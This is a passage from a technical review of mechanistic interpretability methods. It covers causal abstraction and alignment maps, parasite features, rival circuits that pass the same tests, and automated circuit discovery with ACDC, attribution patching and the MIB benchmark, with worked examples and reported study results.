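They also moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space they had found with the map, and recorded how the answer changed at each point. Problems with a carry differed from those without one along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Ordinary problems all lay in a middle region where the answer stayed the same. The results for Pythia's gender rule were similar.

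For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb's. In Pythia-1B this scored 4.3 at the best layer. Singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, and a single direction both separated the inputs and steered the output. The extended map therefore does not make every variable look parasitic, although one control case provides little basis for calibrating the diagnosis.

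Finally, they removed the two-dimensional subspace from Llama's activations at layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If the subspace held the only copy of the carry variable, removing it should have caused far more errors, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits require a carry. The drop is larger than a random removal usually causes, so the subspace may have a minor role.

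The researchers caution that self-repair can hide the effect of a removal, so a small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not use the subspace. The result also does not show that Llama has no carry variable, because the model could store one elsewhere or in a form that no linear map can isolate.

### Grounds for restricting the map

One defence of causal abstraction is that it was never meant to work with arbitrary maps. A researcher should restrict the map for reasons that do not depend on the score it produces. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that these reasons have to come from outside the formalism by proving that relabelling a system's variables with any reversible function yields an exact transformation of it, provided one also relabels the interventions.

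Their example is a circuit with the same structure as the equality task. It compares a first pair of inputs (B1), compares a second pair (B2), and outputs whether B1 equals B2. A different system stores B1 and the final answer D, then copies D to the output. It does not store B2, but one can recover B2 by checking whether B1 equals D. If B1 is false and D is true, for example, B2 must be false. Under this translation, the second system also has a variable for each comparison.

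The translation complicates interventions. Setting B2 to true in the circuit corresponds to making D a copy of B1 in the second system, which replaces D's rule instead of giving D a fixed value. Whether the second system computes both comparisons therefore depends on whether this replacement counts as an intervention on one variable. For a neural network, one might reasonably say it does not, because later layers read the residual stream through matrix multiplication and would need extra steps to recover B2 from B1 and D.

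An argument of this kind counters the any-network theorem, whose map relies on arbitrary non-linear relabelling. It also fits the experiment with built-in algorithms, where linear maps gave better results for the right graph. It is weaker against parasite features, which need only linear maps and sometimes only rotations. The argument may also be wrong for a given variable, and if it is, the restriction will cause the researcher to reject a true graph. Causal abstraction cannot easily test whether the argument holds for that variable, because its results already depend on the kind of map.

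### Demanding that the map generalise

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that it is best to study which computation a system implements in relation to generalisation and prediction. The map in the any-network theorem is an extreme case of overfitting. It assigns an activation to each swap separately, so it gives no reason to expect success on a swap it does not cover.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found some support for this. In their main experiment on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested with different names, they could no longer align the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the non-linear map still had perfect IIA, and the rotation's IIA was reasonably high. Testing with new names therefore distinguished a model that had learned the task from one that had not, which testing with new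 sentences alone had not done.

This reply needs a standard for how new the inputs must be. New inputs of the same kind were not enough in the equality task, where the maps for random networks still exceeded 80 per cent on freshly drawn random vectors. The result with new names comes from only one task, and the search for a map may have failed because of problems in training the map, as it did for one trained Pythia model that had learned the task perfectly well.

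Parasite features are a harder problem for this defence because they generalise. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a request for the overall sentiment. They trained a map to link entertainment with "positive" and food with "negative", regardless of the adjectives, then tested it with nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training. Swaps between the two topics increased the probability of the answer matching this false rule, relative to the other answer, about 37-fold.

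This is to be expected, because the direction that separates food from entertainment and the direction that steers between "positive" and "negative" are both general properties of the model's activations. Joining them requires no memorisation, so a vocabulary test cannot detect the join. A more relevant check is to retrain the map for an effect that the graph does not predict, as in the addition experiment. If swapping the carry can add seven as easily as ten, its success at adding ten is weak evidence for the graph.

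### Predicting wrong answers

Another way to test whether a variable matters is to use it for prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located using familiar inputs can predict when a model will answer unfamiliar ones wrongly. For the price-range task from the Alpaca study, for example, they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, which leaves the correct answer unchanged but leads the model to make more mistakes.

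Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows when one variable V determines the answer:

1. Collect familiar inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new input and record its answer and the activation in V's subspace.
3. Swap that activation into the runs on the familiar inputs.
4. Average the probability that these runs now give the recorded answer.

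A high average means that V alone accounts for the model's answer, as it does on familiar inputs, so the model is probably still using the mechanism that worked there. If the average is low, the model's answer depends on something else and is more likely to be wrong. The method can be used without knowing the correct answer to the new input. A second method, value probing, measures how clearly the activation falls on one side of the boundary between V's possible values.

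The researchers compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained on activations chosen without regard to their causal role. The five tasks included ones on indirect objects, facts and multiple-choice questions. On familiar kinds of input, the causal methods did about as well as confidence scores or slightly better. On unfamiliar kinds, counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. AUROC here is the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one.

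This is evidence that DAS can find variables that are useful beyond the swaps it was trained on. We would not expect a map that had memorised its training pairs to predict mistakes on new kinds of input. But Huang and colleagues took graphs that earlier studies had already tested and located their variables with rotations, so the result supports those graphs and that kind of map, but does not show that more flexible maps are safe.

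The study also did not include a variable known to be parasitic, so it does not show whether prediction can expose one. Llama's carry subspace would be a suitable case. If the model does not use that subspace to add, its contents should be poor predictors of which unfamiliar sums the model will get wrong. Researchers could test this by comparing how well the subspace and the model's confidence predict those errors.

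## Comparing rival graphs that pass the same tests

More than one high-level graph can pass every test described so far. Testing a graph requires only that graph and the network, so a pass doesn't show whether untested graphs would pass too. In the price-range study of Alpaca, two of the four graphs tested passed, and they were compatible because one was part of the other. The study could not show whether an incompatible fifth graph would also have passed.

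Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions allow only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

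A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output learned to compute A xor B. The researchers searched for explanations from both ends.

Starting from the network, they deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still gave the right answer on every input. They then looked for ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. Starting from algorithms, they took formulas for xor and searched for neurons that gave every intermediate variable an IIA of 100 per cent.

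They repeated both searches on networks that computed various logic gates, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The last two columns give the median number of explanations per network.

| Explanation | Xor network | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a circuit and a reading of its neurons | 45,543 | 38 | 910,000 |
| an algorithm and its location | 159 | 8 | 3,700 |

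In the xor network, 85 circuits were perfect, with an average of 536 readings each. The researchers tried only two formulas on this network, and both fitted perfectly, which together accounts for the 159 locations. Across all the networks, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place, and none had exactly one circuit with one reading. The circuit counts for larger networks are lower bounds, since the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

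Another xor network shows where the many readings come from. One of its neurons has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middling one when a single input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. To read it as a gate, one has to choose a threshold that separates 0 from 1:

| Inputs | Activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| one is 1 | middling | 1 | 0 |
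| both 1 | low | 0 | 0 |
| **Reading** | | "not both" | "neither" |

Both readings fit if one reads the later neurons to match, and the same circuit had 24 valid readings in all. Swapping activations between runs could help decide between these two. If a researcher copies the neuron's activation from a run with one input at 1 into a run with both at 0, the variable's value changes under the reading "neither" but not under "not both". The search for readings didn't use such swaps, which is one reason to give more weight to the smaller counts in the table's second row.

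Some of the algorithms that passed the swaps are also less different than they look. In the same network, 4 of 56 formulas for xor had a perfect IIA. Two of them are:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

Two of the four formulas use the same neurons, with 0 and 1 exchanged. The other two add a step that checks again whether either input is 1, which cannot change the answer. All four therefore describe a network that checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. The remaining disagreement is about location, since either of two neurons could stand for "A or B".

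Méloux and colleagues looked for conditions that would reduce the number of explanations. Training a network on several gates at once reduced it, but only up to about four gates. Training to a lower error made little difference. They also trained a much larger network, with 784 inputs, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits, so the full network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any.

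### Circuits that differ but do the same job

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract several and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

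In the task, a form of induction, the model is given A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers grouped tokens into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training text, then drew the tokens for the task from one band or from a mixture of all four. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in each model, for a total of 75.

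In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits came from the extraction itself, although circuits from different bands looked specialised. Two circuits from different bands had on average 37 per cent of their combined connections in common, compared with 38 per cent for two circuits from the same band. Only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections found for a band appeared in all three of its extractions, yet each circuit did about as well on the other extractions' test data as on its own.

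The researchers next took the connections common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found for one band only. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. If the added connections had performed a computation specific to their band, they should have helped much less on the other bands.

In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 per cent accurate on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands were only 72 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger and included most of the connections in the others. A second task, making a verb agree with its subject, also produced different circuits that worked across bands, but with no consistent difference in their size or in which direction they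 transferred better.

They also swapped the residual stream at the final token between prompts from different bands. In every model except the smallest, IIA was at least 94 per cent, whether or not the bands matched. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the best layers for the swap were late ones, such as layer 21 of 24, where the stream may already contain the answer. If it does, the swap reveals little about how the model computed that answer.

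A control experiment makes the main result more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt: copy from the prompt, or ignore it and recall a memorised pair. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying and removing MLPs damaged only the recall, so the two rules used different parts. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for repeated extractions of one rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they exist, at least in small models built to have them.

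### Rival groups of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined parts of three language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each with one to two billion parameters. The models answered questions that required two steps. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", a model must first identify the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba".

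Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. For *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient subset had four to eight neurons, depending on the model.

This need not mean that the model has two separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, so if the model only slightly prefers "Scar", several different small sets of neurons can each change its answer. Separate sets that could each do so existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's preference was weak and in 4 of the 13 where it was strong, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. Requiring only that the answer changes is a lenient criterion here, so more rival graphs pass.

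### Circuits that depend on the analyst

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the method fixed and varied the input. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did the reverse, using GPT-2 small and the indirect-object sentences throughout. The analyses differed in seven respects:

- how to score the importance of a connection
- what to put in place of a removed activation
- which altered sentences to take replacements from
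- how to measure a circuit's performance
- how much performance to require
- which prompt template to use
- which random sample of prompts to use

Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met its own performance requirement. Most pairs of circuits had almost nothing in common. Their median overlap was 4 per cent, though this is far more than the 0.3 per cent expected from random circuits of typical size.

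Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and on few or many components. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement was "early layers, many components" (41 per cent), followed by "late layers, few components" (28 per cent). If everyone used the same performance measure, the rate of disagreement would fall only to 59 per cent. Among circuits of equal size, the rate was 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits, so the circuits contain some information about the model.

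The difference extended beyond wording to which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Mahale measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, and found a value of 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Makou and colleagues, models above 70 million parameters | Mahale |
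|---|---|---|
| What varied | frequency of the tokens | seven choices of method |
| Typical overlap | 37–59% | 4% |
| Circuit accuracy | 88–96% | 51–95%, rising with size |
| Agreement on single inputs | 78–93% | 52–92%, rising with size |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which circuits each study included. Makou and colleagues compared circuits that recovered at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy, except in the smallest model. A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. Circuits of that size were right about half of the time, which is little better than guessing, so two of them will not agree on which sentences they get right. The requirement for passing also varied, with 0.3 per cent of the candidate circuits failing on one of the four performance measures and 78 per cent failing on another.

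Kappa is also a demanding measure for accurate circuits. Suppose two circuits are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of inputs, and kappa is 0. They might still share a mechanism and differ only in the noise that causes their mistakes. For the same reason, the 78 to 93 per cent agreement among the Pythia circuits does not by itself show that they share one. The better evidence is that connections found for one band helped on the others.

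The two results are therefore compatible. Makou and colleagues found different circuits that pass the same demanding test, which is non-identifiability in the strict sense. Mahale's circuits mostly passed different tests, some of them easy. Mahale's study measures how much a published explanation may depend on the analyst's choices, such as the type of ablation, which is known to affect circuit scores. It covers one model and one task, so the rates may differ for other models and tasks.

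### When two graphs count as the same

Counting rival graphs requires a rule for when two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The graphs (x1 + x2) + x3 and x1 + (x2 + x3) always give the same output, but they are not equivalent, because a network that computes x1 + x2 and never x2 + x3 implements only the first. By contrast, a graph that stores −(x1 + x2) and subtracts it from x3 is equivalent to one that stores x1 + x2, if the alignment map may reverse signs. The two xor formulas with 0 and 1 exchanged are equivalent in the same way.

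Equivalence therefore depends on which maps one allows, and with unrestricted maps the distinction between rivals disappears.

The paper also describes a test, called congruity, for whether two models share an interpretation that nobody has written down:

1. Make variants of each model by altering components that do not affect the behaviour.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one network into those of another.
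3. Check whether a model is closer to its own variant than to the other model.
4. Repeat this many times for both models.

If the interpretations are equivalent, a model should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which puts congruity near 1. If the model is always closer to its own variant, congruity is 0.

The researchers first tried this on transformers they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It also reflected how similar different programs were, averaging 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

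On the indirect-object task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them. This matches earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But the researchers made their variants by altering components that those studies had found to be outside the circuit. The test therefore depends on the assumption that these components are irrelevant, so it is not an independent check of the circuits.

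### What uniqueness is needed for

Whether rival graphs are a problem depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is prediction, Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable to accept any explanation that predicts correctly. Rivals that agree on all the inputs of interest are equally useful for those inputs. They can still disagree on new inputs, so this defence covers only the inputs on which someone has compared them.

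When the goal is to control a model, it often does not matter which of several sites a researcher changes, as long as the change has the intended effect. Méloux and colleagues read the reply to the "interpretability illusion" argument partly as a defence of explanations that let people predict and manipulate a model. Removing a behaviour is harder than producing one, because another route that can produce the behaviour on its own may remain.

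Choosing the wrong rival can also lead to a harmful change. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model trained on texts in which all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could represent "doctor" or "male", and both readings fit every training example. If it represents "doctor", the model is biased and one might want to suppress the neuron. If it represents "male", suppressing it would damage correct translations. Lee and colleagues argue that one should decide between such readings before intervening, by testing inputs for which the readings imply different results. In this example, a sentence about a female doctor would distinguish them.

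A claim about the network's mechanism requires the most evidence. Every rival graph must fail the tests unless it is equivalent to the proposed graph or describes the same computation in more or less detail. For example, the claim "the network adds x1 and x2 first" is false if the network actually adds x2 and x3 first, no matter how well the wrong graph predicts the outputs.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the general logic of those systems. Mahale argues that such a description is of little use if a second competent analyst would file a different one, and proposes accepting a statement only if a large enough share of defensible analyses lead to it. For GPT-2, 41 per cent of analyses led to the most common statement, while the most lenient threshold was 80 per cent. Disagreement on this scale is a good reason not to rely on any one analyst's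 statement, though agreement would not prove a statement true, since analysts could all share a mistaken assumption.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different circuit for having one extra node. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts left out of the circuit. They also accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

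A researcher can support a more modest claim, "graph S rather than graph T", by naming the rival T and running a test that T would fail. This doesn't require a list of every possible graph.

### Stating the assumptions

Readers can judge a causal claim only if they know what it assumes. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers should state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result supports a particular causal explanation. They object to papers that offer a score such as IIA or circuit faithfulness in place of these assumptions.

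An audit of 30 papers found none with a section on identification assumptions. However, its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue, so they were unlikely to find a section in the body of a paper. A smaller audit examined the main texts of ten papers, which were chosen deliberately and coded by one person. None had a dedicated section, though six discussed some of their assumptions. This supports the view that such sections are unusual, but it can't be used to estimate how unusual.

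Lin and Liu ask authors to state in their abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. For causal abstraction they name two assumptions. Alignment faithfulness means the match between network and graph still holds under interventions. Optimisation validity means the search found a real match rather than an artefact of the search.

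For the three-number network, the abstract would make the causal claim that x1 and x2 affect the output only through S = x1 + x2, which the network stores at a particular site. The strategy would be interchange interventions with a rotation learned by DAS. The table gives the rest. Its third row goes beyond Lin and Liu's two assumptions because a graph can satisfy both while other graphs pass the same tests.

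| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would count against it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment faithfulness | high IIA on new pairs of inputs | swaps that change the output by the wrong amount | the site may only correlate with S |
| Optimisation validity | the same search fails on an untrained network | the search also succeeds when the labels add an arbitrary 7 to each answer | the high IIA may come from the search |
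| No rival fits the site | the graph T = x2 + x3, output = x1 + T, scores far lower | the rival scores about as well | the site matters, but its content is unknown |

For the third row to separate the two graphs, x1 and x3 must change by different amounts between the base and the source. With (2, 7, 1) as the base and (5, 3, 9) as the source, the graph with S predicts 8 + 1 = 9 and the graph with T predicts 2 + 12 = 14. At this site, an output of 9 counts against T and an output of 14 counts against S.

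A fair comparison should also search for a site that fits the rival graph, and the rival can pass this test near the input, where the network still holds x2 and x3 separately. Replacing both with the source's values gives 2 + 3 + 9 = 14, as T predicts, even if the network never adds x2 and x3. The graph with S passes near the input for the same reason, so the researcher should also try to split the proposed site for S, as Geiger and colleagues did for word entailment. The researcher would look for a smaller subspace where swapping in the source's values changes x1 alone, which would turn the base's answer into 5 + 7 + 1 = 13. If the search succeeds, the site may hold x1 and x2 separately and not yet their sum.

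## Finding a circuit in the network's own wiring

A researcher can start from the low-level graph and delete whatever a behaviour does not need, instead of proposing a high-level graph and then testing it. The remaining components and connections form a circuit. This method removes the need to assume in advance which components take part. But a circuit has no variables or rules, so it is not yet a high-level graph. A circuit for the network that adds three numbers might include the site of S without showing whether that site holds x1 + x2 or x2 + x3.

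### Deleting one edge at a time

Researchers used to find circuits by hand, through long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with ACDC. The user supplies the low-level graph, a set of prompts that produce the behaviour, a corrupted version of each prompt, and a threshold τ. ACDC measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's using KL divergence, and works backwards from the output:

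1. Start with the whole graph, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and choose one of the edges that enter it.
3. Replace what that edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Keep all earlier deletions in force and run the model.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

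Suppose a model has a head A and an MLP C in its first layer and a head B in its second, and τ is 0.05. Leaving out the edges from the input, a sweep might go as follows:

| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence after | Change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | keep |
| C to output | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | delete |
| A to output | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | delete |
| C to B | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.02 | delete |
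| A to B | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.25 | keep |
| A to C | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | delete |

The circuit keeps A, but only for what it sends to B. C drops out because none of its outgoing edges remain. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, not the total increase, so a hundred deletions that each add 0.04 could raise it by 4. The order in which edges are tested can also affect the result, as in other searches that test edges one at a time.

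In the best-known early result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small for Greater-Than, the task of completing a year with a later one. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. ACDC was worse at finding components that work against the right answer. On the indirect-object sentences, it recovered these components, called negative name movers, only when the threshold was very small.

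### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. For a component with activation a, the estimate is

effect ≈ (gradient of the score at a_clean) · (a_corrupted − a_clean).

To estimate an edge's effect, attribution patching multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient of the score at the receiver's input. The estimate is exact if the score depends linearly on the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the score is max(0, a − 2), where a is a component's activation, with a = 1 on the clean prompt and a = 4 on the corrupted one. Replacing the clean activation with the corrupted one raises the score from 0 to 2. But the gradient at a = 1 is 0, so attribution patching estimates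 the component's effect as 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses ten points, which in this example would be 4, 3.7, 3.4 and so on down to 1.3. The gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three, so the average gradient is 0.7 and the estimated effect is 0.7 · 3 = 2.1, close to the true value of 2.

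Attribution patching and integrated gradients both score each edge as if the others stayed in place, whereas mask learning considers many edges together. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its normal and corrupted values, then adjusts these numbers by gradient descent to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible.

### How the methods rank

The MIB benchmark has a track for circuits as well as the one for variables. Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. Mueller and colleagues define

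faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced).

They measure this at sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the graph and summarise the curve with two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so including components that raise the right answer increases it. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any departure from the full model increases it. If circuits of every size produced one and a half times the model's logit difference, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5.

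The table gives CMD, where lower is better, except in the last column. That column shows how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one in a model trained to use a known circuit.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
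| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | not run | not run | 0.74 |

Integrated gradients did best on average, which is surprising because the gradient methods only approximate exact patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is so slow that they had to use fewer prompts, and because the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. Circuits made of whole nodes do poorly partly because including a node means including all of its outgoing edges.

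Later entrants improved on these baselines. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect-object sentences, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, another team, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), resampled the prompts many times and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with integer programming, which chooses them jointly. This lowered CMD from 0.02 to 0.01 for Qwen on indirect objects but raised it from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions.

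By September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the leaderboard with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This form of mask learning, from *Matryoshka attribution* by Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), learns one score per component. At each training step, it draws a random budget k, converts the scores into mask values that add up to k, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. Because k keeps changing, the method learns a single ranking from which one can take a circuit of any size.

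Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits typically exaggerate the model's preference several times over, and it implies an average CMD of at least 4.6. The method is therefore very good at finding components that favour the right answer, but that is different from finding everything that determines the model's answer.

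Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit and giving most of its weight to large circuits. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, just because the circuit eventually includes the whole model. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. Their method and integrated gradients score much closer together on compactness, and which one does better depends on the units. Sampling small budgets more often puts their method ahead but lowers its CPR somewhat.

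### What the researcher still supplies

Researchers who use an automated search must still choose the units, the prompts, the replacement values and the measure of success. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, whose original faithfulness score was 87 per cent, and found that the score could fall below 0 or exceed 100 per cent depending on the method. The score rose substantially when they replaced edges instead of whole nodes. It fell when they used resampled activations instead of mean activations, and when they replaced activations at every token instead of only at the tokens the circuit specifies.

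The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives a faithfulness of 2.5 / 2.5 = 100 per cent. Averaging the two percentages gives (75 + 200) / 2 = 137.5 per cent. On the real prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, so an average near 100 does not mean that the circuit matches the model on a typical prompt.

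Some of this variation reflects real differences in what the circuit has to do. One of the compiled transformers that Conmy and colleagues studied computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero destroys this information but resampling preserves it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with resampling, so ACDC and two other methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed the inconsistency, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

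In language models too, the ablation method changes what a circuit must do. With zero ablation, a circuit for identifying indirect objects must include the components that make GPT-2 predict a name. If researchers instead replace activations with their averages over similar sentences, the circuit only has to select between names. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the reference sentence contains a random third name, the task becomes ranking the correct name above that one. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined without a specified ablation method and metric.

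The circuit can also depend on the wording of the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that integrated gradients produce markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts for the same behaviour, and it proposes a method meant to guarantee that a circuit stays the same when the dataset changes by a limited amount. Such a guarantee would rule out some chance effects of sampling, but a stable circuit can still depend on the choice of ablation.

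Conmy and colleagues automated the search for edges, but people still have to work out what the components do. For the Greater-Than task, Hanna and colleagues had identified early components that respond to the starting year and later ones that favour larger numbers. These labels are hypotheses about variables, and testing them requires the same kinds of swaps as testing a graph proposed from the start. The search narrows down where the variables could be, which makes the choice of site less arbitrary.

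### How known circuits fared in formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits that others had used to evaluate search methods. Two came from compiled transformers. The others were for induction, Python documentation, Greater-Than and indirect objects. An ideal circuit should meet three conditions:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
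- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no unnecessary edges. To judge this, the researchers added random paths to the circuit, then compared the effect of deleting an original edge with that of deleting an added one.

The two compiled circuits behaved as expected. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test. The Greater-Than and indirect-object circuits passed none of the tests. About half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could be removed without much change in faithfulness. ACDC's agreement with the manual Greater-Than circuit is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, because many of the edges ACDC was supposed to recover may not matter.

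The Greater-Than and indirect-object circuits are far from arbitrary, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. But when the researchers used activations from corrupted prompts, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. By itself, a large drop after removal is therefore a poor test of a circuit.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence that a circuit has that property. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real one.

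### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, because smaller circuits are easier to interpret. GPT-2's 32,491 edges have 2^32,491 subsets, so they can't test every one.

No efficient search is likely to find the smallest matching circuit in every case. A network can encode any logical formula by outputting 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Suppose that deleting everything leaves an output of 0. The empty circuit then matches the network on all inputs exactly when the formula can never be true. A method that always found the smallest matching circuit would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a given formula can be true and has no known efficient algorithm. This argument concerns exact agreement on all inputs. On a fixed sample of prompts, checking one circuit is easy, but the number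 of possible circuits is still enormous.

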